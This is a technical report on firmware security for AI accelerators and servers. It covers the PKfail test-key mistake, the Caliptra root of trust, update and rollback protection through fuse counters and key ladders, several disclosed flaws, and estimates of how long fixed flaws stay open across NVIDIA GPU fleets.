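Secure Boot on PCs and servers depends on a "platform key", which controls the list of software the machine will start. AMI supplied its firmware with test keys whose names included warnings such as "DO NOT TRUST", and expected each maker to replace them. Many did not, a mistake that Binarly disclosed in July 2024 and named **PKfail**. The private half of one test key also leaked through a public code repository. Anyone who had it and could gain administrator access to an affected machine could approve malicious boot software while Secure Boot still appeared to be on.

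Binarly listed 813 affected products from makers including Acer, Dell, Gigabyte, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. The affected firmware dated from May 2012 to June 2024. Lenovo had published an advisory about the same mistake in 2016, but other makers kept shipping the keys for another eight years. In September 2024, two months after the disclosure, Binarly reported that about 8% of roughly 10,000 firmware images submitted to its free scanner still contained test keys. Binarly demonstrated an attack but did not report finding one in use.

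In PKfail, the makers left unchanged something they were supposed to replace, so a rule against modifying shared code would not have helped. Caliptra's integrators have a comparable task with the key that unscrambles each chip's factory secret, and the main proof required of them is their own statement that they have done it.

### How far the comparison holds for accelerators

The two cases probably overstate the risk for an accelerator's own firmware. Dozens of companies ship AMI's code on hundreds of boards, while a handful of companies make most AI accelerators. On a Hopper GPU, NVIDIA writes and signs the security firmware itself, and the server maker cannot change it. Only NVIDIA's engineers then have to adapt a fix, although operators still have to install it. BMCs also run web servers and accept network connections, which gives attackers much more to target than a small root of trust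 does.

If Caliptra succeeds, many chip companies would take the same code, add their own firmware around it and sign the result, much as server makers do with MegaRAC. The easiest time to agree on how fixes will reach those chips is before most of them ship.

The MegaRAC flaw directly affects some servers that house accelerators. Eclypsium confirmed it on models including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server that holds eight NVIDIA H100 or H200 GPUs. An attacker who controls the BMC cannot make a GPU accept unsigned firmware, but can switch the server off and hold back firmware updates.

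### The case for forks

Hardware differences make some changes unavoidable. An accelerator with hundreds of internal microcontrollers needs different loading code from a storage drive. Supporting every such need in the shared project would add code and create more places where flaws could go unnoticed. Keeping the core small therefore means leaving some private code outside it.

The right to fork Caliptra matters to companies that do not run the project. The four founders settle its major technical questions, and all of them design AI accelerators that a newcomer might compete with. The right to fork protects the newcomer if the committee refuses a change the newcomer needs or stops supporting the release line it uses. It also lets a company repair a flaw that attackers are exploiting on the same day, without waiting for anyone's agreement. This is a strong argument for keeping the permissive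 licence, though a company can hold the right for years without using it.

**Diversity of flaws** is the most debatable benefit of running different code on different chips. It would limit the damage from any single flaw. Caliptra's specification describes the design as a firm commitment for Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and for AMD's server products, so one flaw in a shared ROM could affect much of the world's cloud hardware at once.

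Forks provide little of that diversity, however. A fork that changes a tenth of the code keeps every flaw in the other nine-tenths and may add some of its own. Diversity comes from separate designs, such as Caliptra and NVIDIA's FSP. These help more against attacks that disable machines than against theft. An operator with two kinds of accelerator can keep half its machines running if one kind fails, but if both kinds hold the same secret model, an attacker needs to break only the weaker one.

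Staying on an old version can sometimes be safer. For example, CVE-2026-7328 was introduced in version 2.1, so chips on the 2.0 line never had it. A company that delays new features but accepts security fixes gets some of this protection, while delaying both is dangerous.

### Remedies

The best starting point is Caliptra's own approach, a small core with vendor code outside it. CHIPS Alliance keeps the scope minimal so that different companies can agree on it, and everyone can then share reviews and fixes for the part that holds the keys. But vendors' versions diverge instead in the code and wiring next to the core, as CVE-2026-7328 shows, so reviewers need to examine the boundary as closely as the core.

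Under an **upstream-first** rule, a company submits each change to the shared project and ships it only after the project accepts it, which keeps private changes from piling up. Anyone can contribute to Caliptra after signing a contributor agreement. The rule needs exceptions for urgent repairs, which a company may have to ship first, and for code that would reveal an unannounced chip. In both cases, the company could agree to submit the change by a fixed date.

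Conformance tests would be the most effective remedy for the errors that integrators make with unmodified code. PKfail was easy to detect because a short program can compare a product's key with a list of known test keys. A Caliptra test suite could make the same comparison on a finished chip, try forbidden bus addresses from each processor, and check that every microcontroller the vendor has declared appears in the attestation. The trademark audit would be a natural place for the project to require such tests instead of statements. The tests would still miss mistakes that nobody thought to test for.

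If a vendor publishes how its code differs from the upstream release, outsiders can reuse an existing review of that release. If the core is unmodified, the vendor only needs to name the release, and anyone can compare digests. If the vendor has changed the code, it would publish the line-by-line differences, so that a reviewer could read a few hundred lines instead of many thousands. A vendor that cannot publish its code could give the differences to a S.A.F.E. reviewer, who would confirm in the short-form report which parts had changed. The same document should include the settings that determine what the core can access.

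Component lists help operators find affected machines. An operator with an accurate list for its BMCs could have searched for old versions of lighttpd in minutes, once someone knew that the old error mattered. The lists are less reliable for forks, because a version number does not show which fixes an engineer has copied in by hand. A scanner may report a flaw that the vendor has already repaired, or miss one that the vendor has reintroduced. The list should name the original version and each copied fix.

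**Support for old release lines** takes the most effort from the upstream project, and the 2.x compatibility rules make it essential. The *Branch Policy* of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, is a useful model. It requires developers to carry each change on the main branch over to future release branches where it applies, so that no fix is lost by accident. Caliptra would need a similar rule for carrying changes back from 2.1 to 2.0.

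CHIPS Alliance's release page gives no end-of-support date for any release line. An integrator choosing a version should ask when support for it will end and compare that date with how long the chip will be in service. A buyer should ask the integrator the same question. If upstream support will end before the chip is retired, the contract should specify who will write fixes after that, because the integrator will then be maintaining a fork.

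## Installing an update and preventing a return to old versions

The operator has to install a fix on chips that may be in the middle of a long training job, and also keep anyone from reinstalling the flawed version, because the vendor's signature on that version stays valid. These aims can conflict, since a chip that refuses all older versions can't go back to one if a new release is faulty.

### Protect, detect and recover

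The NIST guidelines that Caliptra follows, SP 800-193, divide firmware security into three parts. Protection means only an authenticated update can change the firmware. Detection means the device finds corrupted firmware before running it. Recovery means the device, or another component next to it, can then restore a sound version.

As CHIPS Alliance restates the guidelines, an update mechanism must be able to block a return to an earlier version with a known weakness. The means of detecting corrupted firmware must still work after an attack that corrupts it. The guidelines recommend, but do not require, that a device be able to start its own recovery.

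In passive mode, Caliptra's core verifies its own firmware but leaves updates and recovery to other components. If verification fails, the core notifies the rest of the chip, and another component, such as a separate root-of-trust chip on the board, has to supply a good copy. Subsystem mode adds support for both updates and recovery. CHIPS Alliance argues that leaving them out of the core does not weaken security, because an attacker with physical access to the machine can block them wherever they are handled. That is true, but updates also fail by accident, and the chip then needs something that can restore it. A buyer of a passive-mode accelerator should ask which component does this.

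### One update, from delivery to recovery

Suppose an operator has a release with new firmware for Caliptra and for the MCU, the second microcontroller in subsystem mode. The simplest way to install it is with a cold boot:

1. **Delivery.** The operator stores the release where the server's management controller, the BMC, can read it, and restarts the machine. The BMC sends Caliptra's firmware first, then the manifest for the whole chip, then the MCU's firmware.
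2. **Staging.** The first image arrives in pieces of up to 256 bytes. Caliptra's boot ROM collects them in a memory buffer and waits for the BMC to signal that the image is ready to use.
3. **Signature check.** The ROM checks the vendor's and the owner's signatures, as the first section described.
4. **Version check.** It compares the firmware's security version number with the minimum in the fuses.
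5. **Activation.** The ROM copies the programs into the memory they run from and starts the first mutable code. Once the runtime firmware is running, it checks the manifest and the MCU's firmware in turn.
6. **New measurement.** The chip records the new digests and derives new keys from them. Verifiers need the new reference values by this time, or they will reject a chip that the operator has just repaired.
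7. **Recovery.** If the ROM rejects Caliptra's firmware, it posts a failure status that the BMC can read. The chip then needs a reset and another image, so the BMC should keep a copy of the last release that worked.

Step 7 uses the same route as step 1. In subsystem mode, Caliptra starts without its own flash memory and receives its firmware through commands that the Open Compute Project designed for recovering broken devices. Even at an ordinary boot, the chip reports that it is ready for a "recovery image". This design is sensible because each cold boot also tests the recovery route, but it makes the chip dependent on the BMC even for its own repair.

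### Updating a chip while it works

A cold boot interrupts whatever the accelerator is doing, which gives operators a reason to put updates off. A hitless update avoids the restart.

To update Caliptra's runtime firmware, the MCU receives the new image and passes it to Caliptra, whose ROM checks it as it would at a cold boot. If the image fails, the ROM restarts the existing firmware and reports a non-fatal error. The first mutable code can't be updated this way because a new version would need a new identity certificate, and the ROM has already erased the private key needed to sign it. CHIPS Alliance considers keeping that key available after boot a vulnerability.

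The MCU is harder to update, because it normally manages updates and cannot run while Caliptra replaces its program. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* and the main Caliptra specification describe the exchange:

1. The MCU puts the new image in a staging memory. Caliptra hashes it and compares the result with the manifest.
2. The MCU sends the command to activate the image, and Caliptra withdraws the MCU's permission to run.
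3. The hardware lets the MCU finish what it is doing and then resets it.
4. Caliptra copies the image into the MCU's program memory and restores the permission.
5. The MCU's own boot ROM starts the new firmware.

The MCU is unavailable from the reset until the new firmware starts, so the rest of the chip has to hold any requests to it. How well that works depends on the integrator. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, even the MCU's boot ROM is specific to each chip maker, though the project supplies a framework for it. A successful hitless update on one accelerator is therefore weak evidence that one will work on another.

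| | Update with a cold boot | Hitless update |
|---|---|---|
| What it can replace | All mutable firmware | All except Caliptra's first mutable code |
| Interruption | The whole chip restarts | Short pause in the part being updated |
| If Caliptra's new firmware fails the check | Fatal error until a reset | The old firmware continues |
| Measurements held in memory | Start afresh | Carry over from the old firmware |
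| Record of earlier versions | Cleared | Kept until the next cold boot |

A hitless update changes only the running firmware. The operator must also write the new release to permanent storage, or the chip will go back to the old one at its next restart.

Restarting after several hitless updates can also lock software out of its own data. Software often "seals" a secret, encrypting it so that only a chip in a known state can decrypt it. In CHIPS Alliance's example, a processor starts with microcode A, moves to B and then C without a restart, and starts directly with C at the next cold boot. Caliptra derives one key from the history A, B, C and a different key from C alone, so a secret sealed before the restart cannot be decrypted after it. To prevent this, the software has to have Caliptra predict the chip's next key before the restart, then reseal the secret for that key. Caliptra can predict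 the key only if it is already running the firmware it will boot with, since one version cannot calculate another's keys.

Other devices treat updates during use more strictly. The CXL Consortium's *CXL Online FW Activation Capability ECN* (2024), which covers devices that use the CXL standard for attaching memory and accelerators to a processor, requires a device to keep its stored data and answer requests correctly while new firmware takes over, although a failed activation may still require a cold reset. A device that has been locked for confidential computing must refuse new firmware unless someone enabled updates after the lock. While updates are refused, the tenant can be sure that the code it checked is still running, but an urgent fix may have to wait until the tenant's job ends. Caliptra allows the update and records it, so a tenant has to request a new report to find out that the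 firmware changed.

### CVE-2026-5818: a check whose answer did not count

On 23 June 2026, the Caliptra project disclosed that MCU firmware could bypass verification during a hitless update. The vulnerability record, reproduced in Lutra Security's *MCU Firmware Update Authentication Bypass on Caliptra Core* (2026), rates the flaw 7.2 (high) and credits NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team with finding it. The flaw affects Caliptra runtime firmware versions 2.0.0, 2.0.1 and 2.1.0. Versions 2.0.2 and 2.1.1 fix it.

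The mistake was in the code that handles the activation command. When code calls a function, the function passes back a result, called its return value. A verification function can work correctly and still fail to block a bad image if the calling code misreads this result. For example, a function might report both whether it ran without an error and whether the image passed. A caller that looks only at the first part will accept a bad image whenever the check runs without an error. The record classifies Caliptra's flaw as an incorrect check of a return value but does not specify which form it took.

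Writing the firmware in Rust does not prevent this kind of mistake, because the language does not check whether a programmer has tested for the right answer. Carefully chosen return values do not prevent it either, because the caller can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct value. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Runtime Firmware v2.0.1*, the command that verifies a firmware bundle returns 0xDEADC0DE for success and 0x21523F21 for failure. The two numbers differ in all 32 bits, presumably so that a hardware fault cannot easily turn one into the other.

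An attacker needs high privileges to exploit the flaw, which lowers its severity score. The damage could still be considerable, because the MCU fetches and distributes firmware for the accelerator's other microcontrollers. Avoiding hitless updates would not safely replace the fix, because an attacker could still use the faulty command.

An operator can install the repaired runtime without a restart, because the flaw is not in Caliptra's ROM, which checks the runtime image. But any unverified MCU firmware loaded earlier would keep running. The operator should therefore collect an attestation report, install the fix, and then do a cold boot, which makes Caliptra load and check the MCU's firmware again.

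Operators who use a scanner to find affected chips should check its vulnerability data. The description in OSV's *CVE-2026-5818* (2026) lists version 2.0.1 as affected, but the entry's machine-extracted version range lists 2.0.1 as the fixed version. A scanner that relies on the range could miss a vulnerable chip.

### Security version numbers

Installing version 2.0.2 does not by itself stop anyone from loading 2.0.1 again. The security version number can do that, once the operator has raised the minimum stored in the chip. Vendors keep this number separate from the release number and should raise it only when a release repairs a flaw serious enough that earlier releases must never run again. An invented series of four releases shows the effect:

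| Release | Change | Security version number | Runs if the minimum is 4? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First release | 3 | No |
| B | Faster start | 3 | No |
| C | Repairs a serious flaw | 4 | Yes |
| D | New command | 4 | Yes |

With the minimum at 4, the operator can still move from D back to C if D causes trouble.

The minimum version number has to survive a loss of power, and an attacker must not be able to lower it. Fuses meet both conditions because a burned bit stays burned. For the same reason, they cannot hold an ordinary binary counter, since going from 1 (01) to 2 (10) would require a burned bit to return to 0. A fuse counter instead burns a new bit for each step, and the position of the highest burned bit gives the number.

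CHIPS Alliance's fuse map reserves 128 bits for recording the minimum firmware version the chip will accept. If each increase in that minimum uses one bit, the chip can raise it 128 times, and dividing 128 by the number of increases per year gives the number of years the bits will last. The table includes both 128 and 64 because the map carries a note that it needs updating, and the specification's text requires only a counter that reaches at least 64.

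| Increases per year | 128 bits last | 64 bits last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 years | 64 years |
| 4 | 32 years | 16 years |
| 12 | 10 years 8 months | 5 years 4 months |

If a vendor raises the number one or four times a year, either counter should outlast the accelerator. A vendor that raised it with every monthly release could exhaust the smaller counter while the chip was still in use. Skipping numbers also wastes fuses, since going from 4 to 10 uses six positions. CHIPS Alliance expects vendors to use the feature sparingly.

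**The MCU's firmware has a separate counter.** Caliptra authorizes that firmware through the chip-wide manifest. Because an old manifest would authorize old firmware, the manifest has its own version number and its own 128 fuse bits. Raising the minimum version of Caliptra's own firmware would not block a flawed version of the MCU's firmware.

**The integrator can weaken the version check.** In the CHIPS Alliance reference design, the MCU's boot ROM reads the minimum allowed version from the fuses and passes it to Caliptra, so a mistake in that ROM could give Caliptra too low a number. An integrator can also burn a fuse that turns the check off, for example because another chip on the board prevents rollback. Caliptra then records the minimum as zero in its boot measurements. A verifier can catch both cases by comparing the reported minimum with the one it expects.

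### What it costs to raise the minimum

Suppose the operator installs release C, raises the minimum to 4, and a week later finds that C hangs during certain training jobs. Release B ran those jobs without trouble, but the chip now permanently rejects it. The vendor can build a new release that combines B's stable code with C's security repair, but until it arrives, the operator has to put up with the hangs or leave the machines idle.

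CHIPS Alliance calls the ability to return to an earlier release a critical capability for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, so Caliptra separates installing a release from raising the minimum. An operator can install C, keep the minimum at 3, and return to B if necessary. While the minimum stays at 3, an attacker who can deliver firmware to the chip can also return it to B.

The operator should therefore wait for a fixed period between the two actions, which should be short if attackers are already using the flaw. A reasonable order is to install the release on a few machines, extend it to the rest, run normal work for the agreed period, and then burn the fuses. Before burning them, the operator must replace every stored copy of the old release, because a chip with a minimum of 4 will not start if its BMC still sends it B. Spare and replacement chips may arrive with a lower minimum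 than the rest of the fleet, so they need attention too.

An attacker who could burn every fuse in the counter would make the chip refuse every existing release, and nobody could undo the damage. CHIPS Alliance requires chips to authorize requests to burn fuses but lets the integrator choose the method. A later section covers who should be allowed to approve these requests.

### Keeping new secrets from old firmware

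Caliptra has a second defence, which works before anyone burns a fuse. The ROM gives the firmware a secret that depends on its security version number, so that software can use it to encrypt data it wants to keep across updates. CHIPS Alliance calls the arrangement a key ladder. Each key comes from the one above it through a one-way calculation:

*K(n − 1) = KDF(K(n))*

KDF is the key derivation function from the first section. At a cold boot, the ROM starts with the key for the highest possible version number and applies the function repeatedly until it reaches the key for the firmware it is about to start. It gives the firmware only that key. Release C, with number 4, receives K(4) and can calculate K(3), so it can read data that release B encrypted. Release B receives K(3) and cannot calculate K(4) from it.

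If an attacker reinstalls release B, any model weights or passwords encrypted under K(4) stay unreadable. The operator can also return to B for a few days to keep machines running, then regain access to the newer data after reinstalling C. This makes it less risky to delay burning the fuses.

The ladder also gives operators a reason to do a cold boot soon after a hitless security update. The ROM tracks the lowest version that has run since power-on and limits the firmware to that version's key. A chip that moves from B to C without a restart therefore gets K(3), and gets K(4) only after a cold boot. The restriction makes sense because B might have been compromised and left something behind in memory.

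The protection covers only data that software has encrypted with these keys, and an old release can still run on the chip with all its flaws.

### AMD-SB-3033: a repaired flaw that could return

In a case from August 2026, a flaw affecting AMD's EPYC server processors persisted after it was fixed because the old firmware could be restored. EPYC processors are host CPUs, not AI accelerators. They contain the AMD Security Processor, a small processor whose tasks include supporting SEV-SNP, AMD's technology for isolating a virtual machine from the company that runs the server.

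In 2024, AMD patched a flaw that let an attacker run their own code on the Security Processor. According to Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026), someone could reintroduce the flaw by reverting the firmware to a version from before the patch. The attack requires physical access to the machine, and Supermicro reports that AMD considers it outside the SEV-SNP threat model. AMD is still supplying further protections, which it describes as defence in depth.

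These protections need another BIOS update. Supermicro's notice lists fixed versions for 40 motherboards or groups of motherboards, across several EPYC generations from the 7002 to the 9005 series. The company says testing is still under way. Operators who installed the 2024 patch therefore have to update the same servers again, two years later, to protect against the old firmware.

The attack requires physical access, so it is much less of a concern for an operator with a well-guarded building. It matters more to a tenant, because the operator's staff can reach the machines, and to a regulator that wants evidence about the hardware's owner. Confidential computing on a GPU also depends on the host, which was an AMD server in the H100 study, so a tenant relying on it should check the minimum firmware version of both the CPU and the GPU.

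No public source reports such an attack in practice, and Supermicro does not explain in its notice how the new BIOS versions prevent it. The case is good evidence that a patch and a block on older versions are separate protections, and that a vendor can deliver the patch long before the block.

### Tests before accepting an update mechanism

An operator should run these tests on sample machines before buying in quantity, and repeat them when the vendor changes the update code. Some of the tests burn fuses or may leave a chip unusable, so the operator needs a few units it is willing to lose.

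1. Install a valid release by each supported route, attest the chip, do a cold boot, and attest it again. Both reports should show the new version.
2. Change one byte in each part of the release and send it by every route, including hitless updates of the MCU and the other microcontrollers. The device should refuse it each time. A test at boot alone would not have revealed CVE-2026-5818.
3. Send a release signed with the wrong key, one signed with a revoked key, and, where the operator has set its own key, one without the operator's signature.
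4. Raise the minimum on a spare chip and try to load an older release, an older manifest, and an older recovery image. The chip should refuse all three, and its attestation report should show the new minimum.
5. Return from a new release to an earlier one with the same security version number. This should work, since it is the operator's way out of a faulty release.
6. Try to raise the minimum without authorization.
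7. Cut the power during delivery, staging and activation. The chip should come back with either the old or the new version. Then check that it can still attest, because Caliptra's runtime turns attestation off if it finds that a reset interrupted one of its operations.
8. Damage the stored firmware and restore the chip remotely, without opening the server. Record how long this takes and which other components have to be working.
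9. Do a hitless update during a full training job and look for timeouts, lost work and wrong results. In confidential mode, check whether the device refuses the update or the tenant can see that it happened.
10. Seal a secret, perform two hitless updates and a cold boot, and confirm that the software can still open it.

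## Measuring how long a fixed flaw stays open in the field

An update mechanism that passes all these tests protects a chip only once the operator has installed the repaired firmware. Exposure time is the time during which a device in use still runs firmware with a given flaw. Nobody can measure all of it, because a flaw may sit in the code for years before anyone finds it. The measurable part starts when someone reports the flaw to the upstream project:

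*exposure = time to an upstream fix + wait for the vendor's release + server maker's testing + wait in the operator's rollout*

When a vendor writes all its own firmware, as NVIDIA does for its GPUs' security processors, the first two terms both cover time spent inside one company, and outsiders usually see only when that time ends.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an upstream project takes 14 days to repair a reported flaw. The chip vendor issues firmware every 90 days, and the repair is equally likely to be ready at any point in that cycle, so it waits 45 days on average. The server maker then tests the release for 30 days. The operator updates 10,000 accelerators at 200 a day, which takes 50 days, so the average accelerator waits 25 days. These numbers are illustrative, and only the release interval differs in the last column.

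| Step | Days, with releases every 90 days | Days, with releases every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream fix | 14 | 14 |
| Mean wait for the vendor's release | 45 | 15 |
| Server maker's testing | 30 | 30 |
| Mean wait in the operator's rollout | 25 | 25 |
| **Mean exposure** | **114** | **84** |
| **Mean exposure after the fix is public** | **100** | **70** |

Some accelerators wait much longer than average for a fix. If the fix just misses a 90-day release, the last accelerator in the rollout stays vulnerable for 184 days. An attacker may need only one vulnerable machine, so an operator should track the longest waits as well as the mean.

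Monthly releases save 30 days here, while doubling the operator's installation rate would save 12.5. But a 50-day rollout would still be under way when the next monthly release arrived. The operator would have reached 6,000 accelerators by then, and would probably move the other 4,000 straight to the newer release, which contains the same repair.

The bottom row of the table measures from when the upstream project publishes its fix. From then on, attackers know where to look for the flaw, but the average accelerator stays vulnerable for another 100 days. Fixing flaws promptly in public can therefore raise the risk for users whose vendors are slow to ship the fixes.

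### What an embargo changes

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw and its fix secret until a set date, so vendors can prepare their updates. In the 90-day example, the upstream project could give its fix privately to the vendor and the server maker on day 14 and publish it when the server maker finishes testing. The mean exposure would still be 114 days, but the flaw would be public for only the last 25.

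Let *a* be the daily risk of an attack while the flaw is secret and *b* the daily risk once it is public, and treat both as constant:

- Without an embargo, the total risk is 14*a* + 100*b*.
- With an embargo, it is 89*a* + 25*b*.

The embargo lowers the total by 75(*b* − *a*), so it helps as long as publication makes attacks more likely. If attackers already use the flaw, *a* is close to *b* and the embargo barely lowers the total. It also leaves operators without a warning that would let them isolate their machines, so the project should publish early in that case.

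An embargo also needs a limit, or a slow vendor could extend it indefinitely. Under a 2021 policy, Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to produce a fix. If they meet the deadline, it withholds the technical details for 30 days after the fix to give users time to install it. The first three steps in the example take 89 days on average, just within the limit, but 134 days if the fix misses a release. In the extra 30 days, 6,000 of the 10,000 accelerators would get the fix.

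Embargoes can also leak, especially in open-source projects, where code changes are public. Companies planned to disclose the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws on 9 January 2018, but the details came out on 3 January, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to the Linux kernel. OpenPRoT's private copy for security fixes guards against this kind of leak.

A vendor of closed software can release a fix before it describes the flaw. TweakTown's *NVIDIA issues Security Bulletin for GeForce users* dates the repaired Windows driver for recent gaming cards to 28 April 2026, about three weeks before NVIDIA's bulletin. Customers who installed it as a routine update were protected before the flaws became public. Attackers could have compared the old and new binaries in those weeks, although that takes more skill than reading a source change.

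### Firmware that ships with NVIDIA's driver

NVIDIA's GPU driver bulletin of 30 September 2026 covers 114 vulnerabilities. According to Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026), 98 are in the display driver package, some of them in the driver's kernel-mode layer and firmware. NVIDIA rates 63 of these high and 35 medium. The other 16 are in vGPU, software that divides a GPU among virtual machines. HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026) lists CVE-2026-47574, a flaw in the Linux vGPU manager with a severity score of 9.9, as the worst.

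Neither account gives the number of firmware flaws or names the processors they affect. A driver update doesn't change the board's flash memory, so an operator that installs only the September driver may have closed every flaw in the bulletin and still be running old FSP firmware.

The previous driver bulletin, in May, covered 14 vulnerabilities, according to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*. The press accounts do not explain the increase to 114. AI-assisted flaw finding may be one cause, and NVIDIA may also have changed how it searches for or counts flaws.

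A public mirror of NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) dates an earlier driver bulletin to 9 October 2025. Vulners, a site that collects security notices, lists the next two under 28 January and 19 May 2026. The first two intervals are 111 days each, and the third, from the May bulletin to the September one, is 134 days. Vulners' list ends in June, so the last interval would be shorter if NVIDIA issued another bulletin in the summer.

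If NVIDIA delivered repairs only with its bulletins, a 111-day interval between bulletins would mean an average wait of about eight weeks. The real wait is probably shorter, because NVIDIA also releases drivers between bulletins, as it did in April. NVIDIA has not disclosed how long it had known about each flaw, so outsiders cannot calculate the first term of the sum.

### Firmware stored on the GPU board

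NVIDIA delivers board firmware for its own DGX servers in combined packages. Each DGX H100 or H200 holds eight GPUs, and its package covers the motherboard as well as the "GPU tray". NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 Firmware Update Guide* lists seven releases from September 2024 to July 2026, at intervals of 7, 2, 4, 2, 3 and 4 months.

With uneven gaps, half the average gap underestimates the wait, because a repair is more likely to become ready during a long gap than a short one. For gaps *L₁*, *L₂* and so on, the mean wait is:

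*mean wait = (L₁² + L₂² + …) / 2(L₁ + L₂ + …)*

For these releases, that gives 98 / 44, or about 2.2 months, whereas half the average gap is 1.8 months. One seven-month gap accounts for half of the 98.

Even these intervals understate the time between updates to the GPU firmware itself, since a new package can contain an old GPU component. The H100's VBIOS has the same version number in NVIDIA's *Version 25.10.1*, from October 2025, as in NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.07.2*, from July 2026. The GPU tray's external root of trust did not change either. This does not show that a flaw stayed open for nine months, because NVIDIA may have had nothing to fix.

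The file names suggest another delay. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.2* lists a GPU tray package with 251020 in its name. If that is a date, NVIDIA built the package on 20 October 2025 and included it in a complete DGX release five months later. Testing could explain the gap, and NVIDIA may have supplied the package to other customers sooner.

CVE-2024-0141 gives a better idea of public exposure. GCVE (2025), a vulnerability database, published the record for this flaw on 5 March 2025. The flaw was in the VBIOS of eight-GPU Hopper boards, and a tenant could use it to put a GPU into a bad state and deny service to others. A notice circulated by ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists firmware 1.6.0 as the first fixed version.

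The newest complete release for the DGX H100 at that time was NVIDIA's *Version 24.09.1* (2024), which contained an affected version of the GPU firmware. The next complete release came in April. Unless NVIDIA supplied the GPU firmware separately, an owner who relied on complete releases had no repaired package for at least 27 days after the flaw became public. The US agency CISA recorded no known exploitation when the flaw became public.

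NVIDIA can deliver fixes faster on newer machines. The *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* describes an August 2026 release with security fixes for the GPU tray, one month after the previous release. The release notes do not say when NVIDIA learned of the flaws, so the one-month gap between releases does not show how long the fixes took.

### How quickly operators install updates

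NVIDIA's bulletins and firmware guides do not record how many machines have installed a driver or board firmware update, or how long the rollout took. Large cloud companies could publish these figures, because they can query the version on each of their machines. Without such data, outsiders cannot tell whether the 25-day mean rollout in the example is typical or optimistic.

Individual cases show only that old versions remain in use. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for a financial company's servers asked which of its GPUs needed the May driver update. The post lists 11 servers with 55 GPUs, running five different driver versions.

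ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* gives the first repaired version in each driver branch, which the list can be checked against. Twenty GPUs had a repaired driver, and another 31 had an older version than the first repaired one in their branch. The last four, all H100s, used a branch for which ASCII.jp lists no repair, so the owner would have to move them to a different branch. One site is little evidence about the industry, but it shows that a single operator can have current and vulnerable machines side by side.

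The poster asked whether patching was mandatory on these machines, since they have no outside network connection and an attacker would need local access. Isolation reduces the risk but does not remove it, because an employee or a malicious program brought in with other software could have local access. On a shared server, so may every tenant who can run code on the GPU.

Operators usually hear about a flaw long before they finish fixing it. OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, warned its sites about the May driver flaws in a notice numbered 18 May, around when NVIDIA published them.

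### Why operators wait

Installing the firmware takes little time, so the delay comes from the work around the installation. NVIDIA's July 2026 guide for the DGX H100 lists about 11 minutes for the GPU tray and 69 to 85 minutes for the motherboard tray. In the example, 200 accelerators a day would be 25 eight-GPU servers, and updating their GPU trays one after another would take less than five hours.

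An update interrupts jobs. If one server goes offline and no spare takes its place, a training run spread over thousands of accelerators may have to stop and resume from its last saved state, so operators prefer to wait until the run ends. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.03.1* describes a fix for a VBIOS fault that made GPUs hang after more than 60 days of continuous operation. The fault suggests that some customers go two months without a restart, and it shows that postponing an update can also interrupt jobs.

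The operator also has to **requalify** its software, testing that everything still works with the new version. The DGX H100 firmware release of March 2026 supports version 7.4.0 of NVIDIA's DGX operating system, and the July release supports 7.5.0. To stay on a combination NVIDIA supports, an operator may therefore have to update the operating system along with the firmware, though both releases also support the older 6.2.1.

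Other software companies may also have to test a fix. Dassault Systèmes' *July 2025 NVIDIA Software Driver Fix Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) lists compatible drivers for the company's certified workstations and virtual desktops. The notice is dated 3 September, at least 34 days after NVIDIA's July bulletin. These are design workstations, not AI servers, but an operator whose applications need a similar certificate faces the same wait.

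New firmware also changes the reference values used in attestation. The operator has to send the new values to every tenant and auditor before installing it, so one slow tenant can delay the update on a shared machine. Updates can also repair attestation. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.05.1* lists a fix for a network chip that failed to report its measurements.

**Fear of failed devices** is reasonable when a board holds eight expensive GPUs. If one board in a thousand failed during an update, the operator in the example, with 1,250 boards, would expect to lose one or two. The operator would notice that loss the same day, whereas an unrepaired flaw usually has no visible effect until someone exploits it. Some failures are harmless. According to Dell's *PowerEdge* support article on the HGX H100, NVIDIA's eight-GPU board for other server makers, an update through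 the server's management controller can fail just because the server is switched off.

Poor information adds to the delay. NVIDIA's May bulletin at first listed some wrong driver versions, and GamingOnLinux's *NVIDIA reveal more GPU driver security flaws for May 2026* (2026) reports that NVIDIA supplied corrections after the site asked about them. NVIDIA's *DGX H100/H200 System Firmware Update Guide Version 25.04.3* describes a fix for a fault in DGX H100 servers that had prevented operators from querying GPU firmware versions through Redfish, a standard management interface. Operators of affected servers could not use Redfish to check which GPUs were still exposed.

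### Shortening the wait

A staged rollout can be faster than a cautious rollout at a constant rate. The operator in the example could update 100 accelerators at once, watch them for five days, and then update the rest at 400 a day. The mean wait would fall from 25 days to about 17, and a faulty release would affect 1% of the machines before anyone noticed. Machines shared by several tenants should be updated early, because more people can attack them.

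Vendors can make requalification easier by releasing security repairs separately from other changes. NVIDIA does this for some old GPUs. Gizchina's *NVIDIA Delivers Massive Security Patch for Older Graphics Cards* (2026) describes a security driver for three older generations that no longer receive regular gaming updates, one of which includes the V100 data-center card. The B300 release of May 2026, by contrast, combines security repairs with fixes for fan speeds and network hardware, so an operator that wants only the security repairs still has to test everything else.

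Server makers can limit that choice further. On one server, Lenovo combines the update for the GPU board's management controller with updates for the processor and GPU firmware. This prevents mismatched versions but makes each update larger. Server makers could save more time by testing a vendor's release before it is final. In the example, this could remove up to 30 days without reducing testing.

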